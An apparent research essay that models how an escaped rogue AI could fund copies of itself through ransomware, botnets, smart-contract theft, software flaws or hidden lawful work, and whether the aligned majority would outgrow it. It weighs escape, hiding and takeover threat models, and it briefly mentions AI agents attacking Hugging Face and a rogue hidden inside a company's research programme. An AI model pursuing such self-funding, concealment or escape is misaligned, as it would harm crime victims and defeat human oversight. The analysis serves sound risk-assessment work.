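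It is hard to say how much the takedown achieved. Botnets often flood websites with traffic until the sites stop working, and the largest of these attacks increased sixfold in the three months after the takedown, as attackers turned to methods that rely less on botnets. Cloudflare (2026), a company that blocks such attacks, counted 805 very large ones in the second quarter of 2026. Its earlier report (Cloudflare, 2026) counted 935 in the first half of the year, which leaves only 130 for the first quarter. The count fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare noted that this drop coincided with the action against the four botnets, but the timing fits poorly because attacks rose first.

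Smaller attacks kept increasing too. Cloudflare blocked about three times as many attacks in the third quarter as it had a year earlier. The trend in Europe seems to have been different. In *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, Woollacott (2026) reports figures from the security company Link11 that show 42% fewer attacks in the first half of 2026, though the attacks were more intense.

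Meanwhile, new devices to hijack keep appearing. In CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, the security researcher Zach Edwards attributes the growth of botnets to people buying more and more "weird internet-connected stuff". Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites* counts nearly 20 million internet addresses a day across more than 30 malicious proxy botnets. That overstates the number of devices, because home connections often change address. In August 2026, ten years after Mirai, Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* described a new botnet built on Mirai's framework.

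A television box can't run a capable AI model, so a rogue AI that captured two million of them couldn't run copies of itself on them. It could rent them to other criminals, as botnet operators do, or use them to hide where its own traffic came from. To run more copies, it would have to spend the rental income on computing power.

### More ransomware attacks for the same money

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, then demand payment. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, traced about $820 million in payments in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024. Gangs claimed nearly 8,000 attacks, 50% more than the year before (Poddar, 2026, *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*). The share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%,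 the lowest on record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (The Record gives 28%).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments | $892 million | $820 million |
| Claimed attacks | about 5,300 | about 8,000 |
| Payments per claimed attack | about $167,000 | about $103,000 |

Chainalysis will probably raise its 2025 total as it traces more payments, just as it raised its 2024 total from a first estimate of $813 million. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that a final figure of $900 million would turn the 8% fall into an increase of less than 1%. Even then, 50% more attacks would have brought in almost no extra money.

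The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder gangs were working. They usually publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so more refusals would raise the number of claimed attacks even if the true number stayed the same. But refusals alone don't explain why the total stopped growing, or why it was still below the 2020 and 2021 totals.

Criminals who break into company networks often sell the access to ransomware gangs. Poddar reports that the typical price fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If break-ins were the bottleneck, gangs would have bid the price up, so they seem to be short of victims who will pay. A rogue AI that was very good at breaking in would be supplying access that criminals already have in surplus.

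Breaking up large gangs didn't stop ransomware attacks either. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 51 active groups in early 2024 and a peak of 85 before the number fell in early 2026. Computing reports that major operations fragmented during the same period. Reuter's argument that illegality keeps firms small fits the fragmentation, but not the later consolidation. Excluding one gang that had claimed about 390 victims in a single burst, Check Point found 5.3% more victims in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before.

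Ransomware therefore looks like the phishing commons past its peak. Companies replace what they lost and are worth attacking again each year, but extra effort no longer increases total payments. A small actor can still grow by taking market share from other gangs. If a rogue AI started with 0.01% of the market, or $82,000 a year, it could double its income many times before the flat total limited its growth. *Computing* links the fall in payments to better responses by victims, stricter regulators and international police work. All three would affect an AI as much as a human gang.

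### What newly found smart-contract flaws are worth

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and carries out trades or loans automatically. Anyone can read the code of many such contracts, and a flaw may let an intruder take the money at once, without finding a victim willing to pay. Theft from smart contracts might be easier to automate than any other kind.

In a project published by Anthropic in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used simulations to measure how much AI agents could steal. Ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Some models might have read about the original attacks in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had hit after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of these, for a simulated total of up to $4.6 million. The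 amount that the best models could steal from such contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

That growth came from better models, and a rogue AI running one fixed model wouldn't get it just by adding copies. Two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the money. The value of a theft depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complicated the flaw was. As with any growth where a few lucky winners take most of the gains, an average across a few such targets is a poor guide to what a typical actor would earn.

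#### A scan that barely paid for itself

Past thefts show how much money vulnerable contracts held, but not what it costs to find them. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, apparently the same two.

| GPT-5's scan of 2,849 contracts | |
|---|---|
| Cost of running the agent once per contract | $3,476 |
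| Simulated revenue from two flaws | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |

The researchers regard this as proof that profitable theft by an autonomous agent is technically possible, but it would be a slow way to grow. The contracts had appeared on one blockchain over six months, so the profit comes to about $36 a month, enough to rent one A100 processor for a day. A second scan of the same contracts would have cost about as much and probably found little more. Ten copies that each scanned every contract would have spent almost $35,000 to find roughly the same $3,694.

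The result depends heavily on timing. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. An actor that checked contracts continuously might have caught it then, but would have had competition. A well-meaning hacker got to the $2,500 first and returned it to its owners. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

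Costs are also falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text an agent had to process for each successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same budget would produce about 3.4 times as many exploits. With the same reduction, GPT-5's scan would cost about $1,000 and its profit would rise to $2,700, provided nobody else ran it. But developers could run the same scan on a contract before releasing it, at an average cost of $1.22 in the experiment. Each scan that found a flaw in time to fix it would remove a target for everyone else.

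Newer models also gained less from repeated attempts at the same contract than models from a year earlier did. Xiao and colleagues think this is because newer models find the best approach sooner. So as a model improves, sending more copies of it at one target adds less.

The scan covered only one blockchain, and neither of the flaws it found was worth much. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts. One theft of that size would transform a small rogue AI's prospects. But an AI couldn't plan on repeating it, because few contracts hold so much, and their owners and many rival attackers are examining the same code.

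### Whether software is running out of flaws

Smart contracts are a small part of the world's software, and flaws in other software matter more to an AI that wants access to servers. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

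People may find a record number of flaws because many remain, or because new search methods are depleting them faster. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Flaws can be estimated in a similar way. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 in total that such teams could find. If only two are the same, there are probably about 5,000.

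By this method, the two agents in the smart-contract experiment had found every flaw that agents of their ability could find in the contracts they searched. But AI models tend to notice the same things, so the overlap in their findings makes the total number of flaws look smaller than it is. A stronger model might also have found flaws that both agents missed. For ordinary software, the sign that flaws are running out would be different companies' models repeatedly reporting the same ones.

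After a software flaw is found, attackers can still exploit it until someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more there that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore fixed, and the rest were still open to any attacker who found them independently. Machines can also stay vulnerable for months after a fix comes out, as happened with Slammer.

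New code also adds to the stock of flaws. Suppose a group of programs contains 10,000 serious flaws, its maintainers fix 3,000 a year, and new code adds 2,000, so the stock shrinks by 1,000 a year. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, new code adds 4,000 flaws a year and the stock grows by 1,000. But AI could also make new code safer, for example by checking it before release. The 2026 figures don't show which effect is larger, and there is no sign in them so far that attackers are short of flaws to exploit.

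A rogue AI would probably not run out of software flaws in general, but it might run out of flaws in servers powerful enough to host it. Those servers are fewer and more valuable, and their owners have more reason to install fixes promptly.

### Lawful work when every AI can do it

Honest online work is the largest pool, and it refills every day as customers place new orders. In 2025 the best agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Better models will be able to do more of this work, but that won't necessarily help a rogue AI, because its competitors can run the same models or better ones.

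Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job that an AI can do with $5 of computing. The first AI to offer the service might charge $150 and keep $145. Once twenty sellers have equally good models, each can win more orders by charging slightly less than the others, until the price falls close to $5, say to $6. If customers order twenty jobs instead of one at that price, the twenty sellers make a combined profit of $20, or $1 each, and the customers get most of the benefit.

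In this example, the pool of work is far larger than before, but the margin that would pay for new copies has disappeared. A fast-growing market could still support many copies that broke even, though they would have no money left over to fund growth.

Lower costs would protect a rogue AI from competition. If competition reduced the revenue of the copy in the monthly budget from $1,800 to $1,500, a copy on a rented processor would make no profit, while one on a stolen processor would have $1,080 left. The AI would then be limited by the supply of processors worth stealing. Customers may also prefer sellers with a known name and a record of good work, which an AI in hiding would find hard to offer unless it took over somebody else's account.

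### How many copies each pool could pay for

The copy in the monthly budget costs $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. Most items in that budget are invented, but it gives a rough way to compare the markets. The table shows how many copies each market could support for a year if a rogue AI took all the money in it and had no other expenses. The table includes Herley and Florêncio's 2008 estimate for phishing, which covers only the United States.

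| Source of money | Does it refill? | Amount | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts on one blockchain, at the rate in the 2025 scan | Yes, as developers release more | $7,400 a year | 0.4 |
| Phishing in the United States | Yes, but overuse depletes it | $61 million a year | 3,400 |
| One theft the size of Balancer's | No | $120 million | 6,700 |
| Ransomware | Yes, with little growth since 2024 | $820 million a year | 46,000 |

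Cheaper computing would raise all these numbers, but also those of any rival with the same model. A larger model would lower them. One online estimate gave 160 processors for a ten-terabyte model. Renting that many at the price of an A100 would cost about $2.1 million a year, so all of the world's ransom payments would cover about 390 such installations. Each could serve many agents at once, but such a model needs newer processors, which cost more than A100s.

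The table omits worms and botnets because nobody has a reliable total for what they earn. They supply machines more than money. Code Red and Slammer infected a nearly fixed pool of servers, which shrank as owners made repairs. Mirai and Kimwolf use household devices, and that pool grows as people buy more of them. But these devices, though the easiest to replace, are too weak to run a capable model.

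At first, a small rogue AI would need only a small share of any of these markets. One per cent of ransomware revenue would pay for about 455 copies, just under the threshold of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example. Growing much further would be harder. Running 10,000 agents, as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would cost $180 million a year, more than a fifth of what ransomware victims paid in 2025.

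## Whether the same returns help the aligned majority more

A rogue AI that found the money to run 10,000 copies would still be running the model it escaped with, while its former developer and other AI companies kept training better ones. These companies are far larger, and they could also use any advantage of size that helps the rogue. How quickly their lead would grow depends on how much a better model adds to output and how soon the rogue could obtain one.

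### Copied weights and the cost of training

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has processors for. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI a source of increasing returns that human workforces lack. Its model assumes that twice as many copies of the same AI produce twice as much. It also assumes that developers can trade one kind of computing for another, because a better-trained model needs less computing to do the same work. Together, these assumptions give

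output = I × T^c

where I is the computing that runs the model and T is the computing that trained it. If c is 1, a model with ten times as much training does the same work at a tenth of the running cost. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both I and T then quadruples output, so an actor that splits its computing between them in fixed proportions has a growth exponent φ of 2.

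A rogue AI that copies a model's weights gets T without having to supply it, but T then stays fixed. Suppose the majority has 10,000 units of each kind of computing, and the rogue has the same weights and one unit to run them on.

| | I | T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Rogue | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Majority after doubling its computing | 20,000 | 20,000 | 400 million |
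| Rogue after doubling its computing | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The rogue starts out as productive as the majority per unit of computing used to run AIs, because its weights contain the know-how that Xu and Shulman emphasise. After both sides double, it is only half as productive per unit as the majority, because it has constant returns while the majority has increasing returns.

Training the copied model further wouldn't help a rogue of this size much. One more unit of computing used for training would raise its output by 0.01%, while one more unit used to run the model would double it. With c = 1, training is worthwhile only once the rogue has more than 10,000 units, the amount used to train the model it copied. Training for one narrow trade might be worthwhile sooner, but the formula doesn't distinguish narrow skills from general ones.

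On the other hand, the rogue doesn't have to use any of its chips for training. Epoch AI describes an imaginary economy in which AIs manufacture computer chips, the chips never wear out, and all output goes into making more chips. Half the chips train models and half run them. The table adds a small rogue in the same economy that uses all its chips to run copies. Each figure is a multiple of that actor's starting size, with c = 1.

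| Time | Majority | Rogue with its original weights | Rogue that always has the latest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 399 | 20 | 159,000 |

With its original weights, the rogue gains share until about t = 1.3, returns to its starting share by t = 2.2, and then falls far behind. If the rogue could get each new model as soon as the majority finished training it, it would grow at twice the majority's percentage rate throughout, because the majority would be using half its chips for training that benefited both sides.

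The majority's growth in this example becomes infinite shortly after t = 3, so the formula must fail before then. Epoch AI expects the trade-off between training and running to hold only over a limited range, because more training eventually stops improving performance on a given task. From then on, the majority would have constant returns too. Until then, a rogue AI's access to new weights could matter more than its number of processors.

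### The experience gap

Learning-by-doing also favours the majority. On the learning curve described earlier, an actor with a ten-thousandth of the majority's experience has costs about 19 times the majority's, and an actor with a billionth has costs about 790 times the majority's.

Most of this gap closes if the rogue also learns from even a small share of everything the majority does. The table shows the effect for a rogue that starts with a ten-thousandth of the majority's experience.

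| Share of the majority's experience that leaks | Rogue's costs relative to the majority's |
|---|---|
| None | 19 times |
| 1% | 4.4 times |
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times |

Leaks also stop the cost gap from widening. If 10% of the majority's experience always reaches the rogue, the rogue's costs stay at about twice the majority's, however quickly the majority gains experience.

A newly escaped AI would probably start near the bottom of the table in ordinary work such as programming, which its training covered well. It would move up as the majority learned things it didn't. How fast it moved would vary by trade, because programmers publish much of their code, while banks have good reason to keep their methods of detecting fraud secret.

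### Whether the largest bloc would outgrow everyone else

Tom Davidson considers a much larger contest in the Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world. He expects that once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. If growth depended on size in the same way for every country and none traded, the largest would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

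Countries that trade with each other count as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined.

A rogue AI with 0.01% of output could not win such a contest by itself. But if it posed as an ordinary company, it could trade within the bloc and benefit from the bloc's growth. Its share of output would then stay about the same, apart from what it spent on hiding. Hidden trade could keep the rogue from falling behind, but it gives no reason to expect its share to snowball.

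Davidson also considers a country that stops trading. It might lose two-thirds of its output while it rebuilt industries it had relied on other countries for, and it could accept that loss if it expected to dominate later. A rogue AI would be in a far worse position, because it has no chip factories or power stations and could not build them in secret. If banks and hosting companies managed to shut it out, it would have only the resources it could steal.

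Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that technology spreads. The leader has to do the hard work of discovery, while others can copy the results. He thinks a leading country could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort, because its own companies would want to sell their products abroad. For example, American AI systems might earn the most by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany.

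The same commercial pressure would help a rogue AI, because a company that sells AI services to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them is a rogue using a false name. But a rogue can copy software far more easily than a factory, so it would catch up faster in hacking than in anything that needs physical equipment.

Davidson also thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of factories and machines would have to double them every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. A rogue that started with $1 million would need 29 doublings, or nearly two and a half years at the same pace. Davidson originally estimated that each doubling would take about a year, in which case the rogue would need 29 years, but he now thinks faster doubling is more plausible. These calculations assume that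 everyone else's equipment stops growing in the meantime.

### Whether the majority could copy the rogue's strategy

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an argument for the majority that does not depend on a growth equation. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people whose AI systems are on their side control the other 99%. They could divide into 99 groups, each the size of the unaligned AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI did to gain influence. Each group should do as well as the AI on average, so people should end up with 99% of the influence. They could do even better by working together to shut the AI down.

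Christiano called the premise behind this the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people can do whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, and can still decide later how to use that influence.

Diminishing returns may not let a small rogue catch up, because the aligned majority can choose its own structure. Its members can pool their resources if returns increase, or split into small groups that each grow as fast as the rogue if returns diminish.

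Christiano himself described many ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people might not know how to build AI systems that are both capable and on their side. An unaligned AI would then be better at planning than any AI they could trust. It could also threaten to kill people, who might have no equally effective threat to make in return.

Another weakness is that many people care more about the present than the distant future. Christiano thinks this gives an unaligned AI a one-time advantage. If the majority devoted only a fifth of its resources to long-term influence, a rogue with 0.01% of all resources could have about 0.05% of the resources devoted to that purpose. A critic replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's value. This worry is serious if unaligned AIs start with a large share of resources, but less so if they start with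 one server.

The same critic raised a problem with AI systems that defer to their users. People make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with them will compete less well than one that overrides them. Users might also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that people could give their AI a broad instruction, such as acquiring flexible influence for them to use later, and leave the details to it. This would work only if they could trust the AI with that freedom. Christiano also worried that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea.

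Theft is another problem for the assumption, because a rogue AI can grow by robbing the majority. If 99 law-abiding groups each lost 0.1% of their resources to a rogue the same size as each of them, the rogue would grow by about 10%. If the groups copied its strategy and robbed each other, they would only move resources around among themselves. They would have to defend themselves better instead, which requires them to spend money on protection and share what they know about attacks.

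### How quickly AI abilities spread

Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two results. An "access effect" lets poorer actors afford existing abilities. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A "performance effect" also lets every actor train a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders can keep their lead.

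The lead shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because the leaders stop improving while others catch up. In direct contests such as automated trading, even a slight lead can decide the outcome. For a rogue AI, breaking into an unpatched server is a task with a ceiling, while staying hidden is a contest with defenders who may have a better model.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their lead to defend everyone else. Even without a better model, these developers could run far more copies. But the researchers warn that this might not be enough where attack is much easier than defence.

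#### Small budgets against large ones

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually fade. They compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They measured ability by training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

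The gap between the two first grows, then shrinks because each extra dollar improves the loss by less. The researchers' formula puts the peak at a little over three years, although Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* gives roughly five. After ten years, the gap is less than half its peak, even though the large developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much. The gap closes faster for someone who only wants to run models, because the largest model a fixed budget can run grows about ninefold a year. That would help a rogue AI, which doesn't need to train its own model.

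A small difference in training loss may still matter a great deal in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper. It proves that the gap between cheap models and the best-funded ones always closes on measures with an upper limit, but shows that it can persist or widen on measures without one. In one example, a software engineer checks an AI's work every few hours and wants it to be right. The score can't exceed 100%, so cheap models catch up. A second engineer wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, and on that measure the best-funded models keep their lead.

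A rogue AI's chance of breaking into a particular server has an upper limit, but there is no upper limit on how long it can operate without making a mistake that exposes it. An AI with a small budget would therefore catch up with better-funded ones at breaking into servers long before it caught up at avoiding such mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

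#### How far behind the downloadable models are

A rogue AI that can't steal the newest weights could download a free model instead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the free model's score. On December 3, the best free model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true delay could be longer.

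Other measures also give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months in 2026 on its general index of AI ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a delay of six to seven months in hacking, the ability a rogue might need most. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the private results may be a better guide.

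Epoch AI's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much these delays reduce the work a model does per processor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year. Together, these raise the effective amount of training computing 12- to 15-fold a year. If c = 1, a model 93 days behind the best one would do about half as much work per processor, and a model six or seven months behind would do between a fifth and three-tenths as much.

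In the chip economy described earlier, a rogue with the latest weights grew twice as fast as the majority. At today's pace, a three-month delay in getting those weights would slow the rogue to about the majority's growth rate, and a delay of six or seven months would slow it to roughly half that rate. Too much in this example is invented for it to be a forecast, but it suggests that a few months' delay could decide whether a free-riding rogue gained share or lost it.

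### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI companies could have strongly increasing returns in AI research. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate even if companies added no more staff or computing. In a simplified form, their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

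- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured on Epoch AI's index, at about 6.5. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each one-point gain on that index would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

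The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers, but Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, but that the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

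This conclusion depends on the inputs. The researchers used a 2024 estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. The higher estimate would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. But staff probably overestimated their own gains. If AI had made them only twice as productive, the 9% would fall to about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds, and the condition would fail either way.

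Research could also run into diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Each further improvement then takes more effort than the last.

If AI research accelerated, a small rogue AI would have trouble joining in. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, and a rogue with a few hundred processors could not run many experiments. Stealing a company's newest algorithms might not help much either. One study they cite found that algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so the best ideas may need a lot of computing to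 be useful.

Acceleration would also make any fixed delay a greater disadvantage. At today's pace, a model three months behind has about half the effective training of the best one. If progress ran twice as fast, it would have about a quarter. But the delay might shrink if AI also made it easier for others to copy each new model.

The majority has these advantages only while developers control the AI systems that do their research. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on their developer's computers. A rogue AI hidden inside a company's research programme could use the newest weights and thousands of processors without paying for them, and it would share in the company's increasing returns until somebody noticed it.
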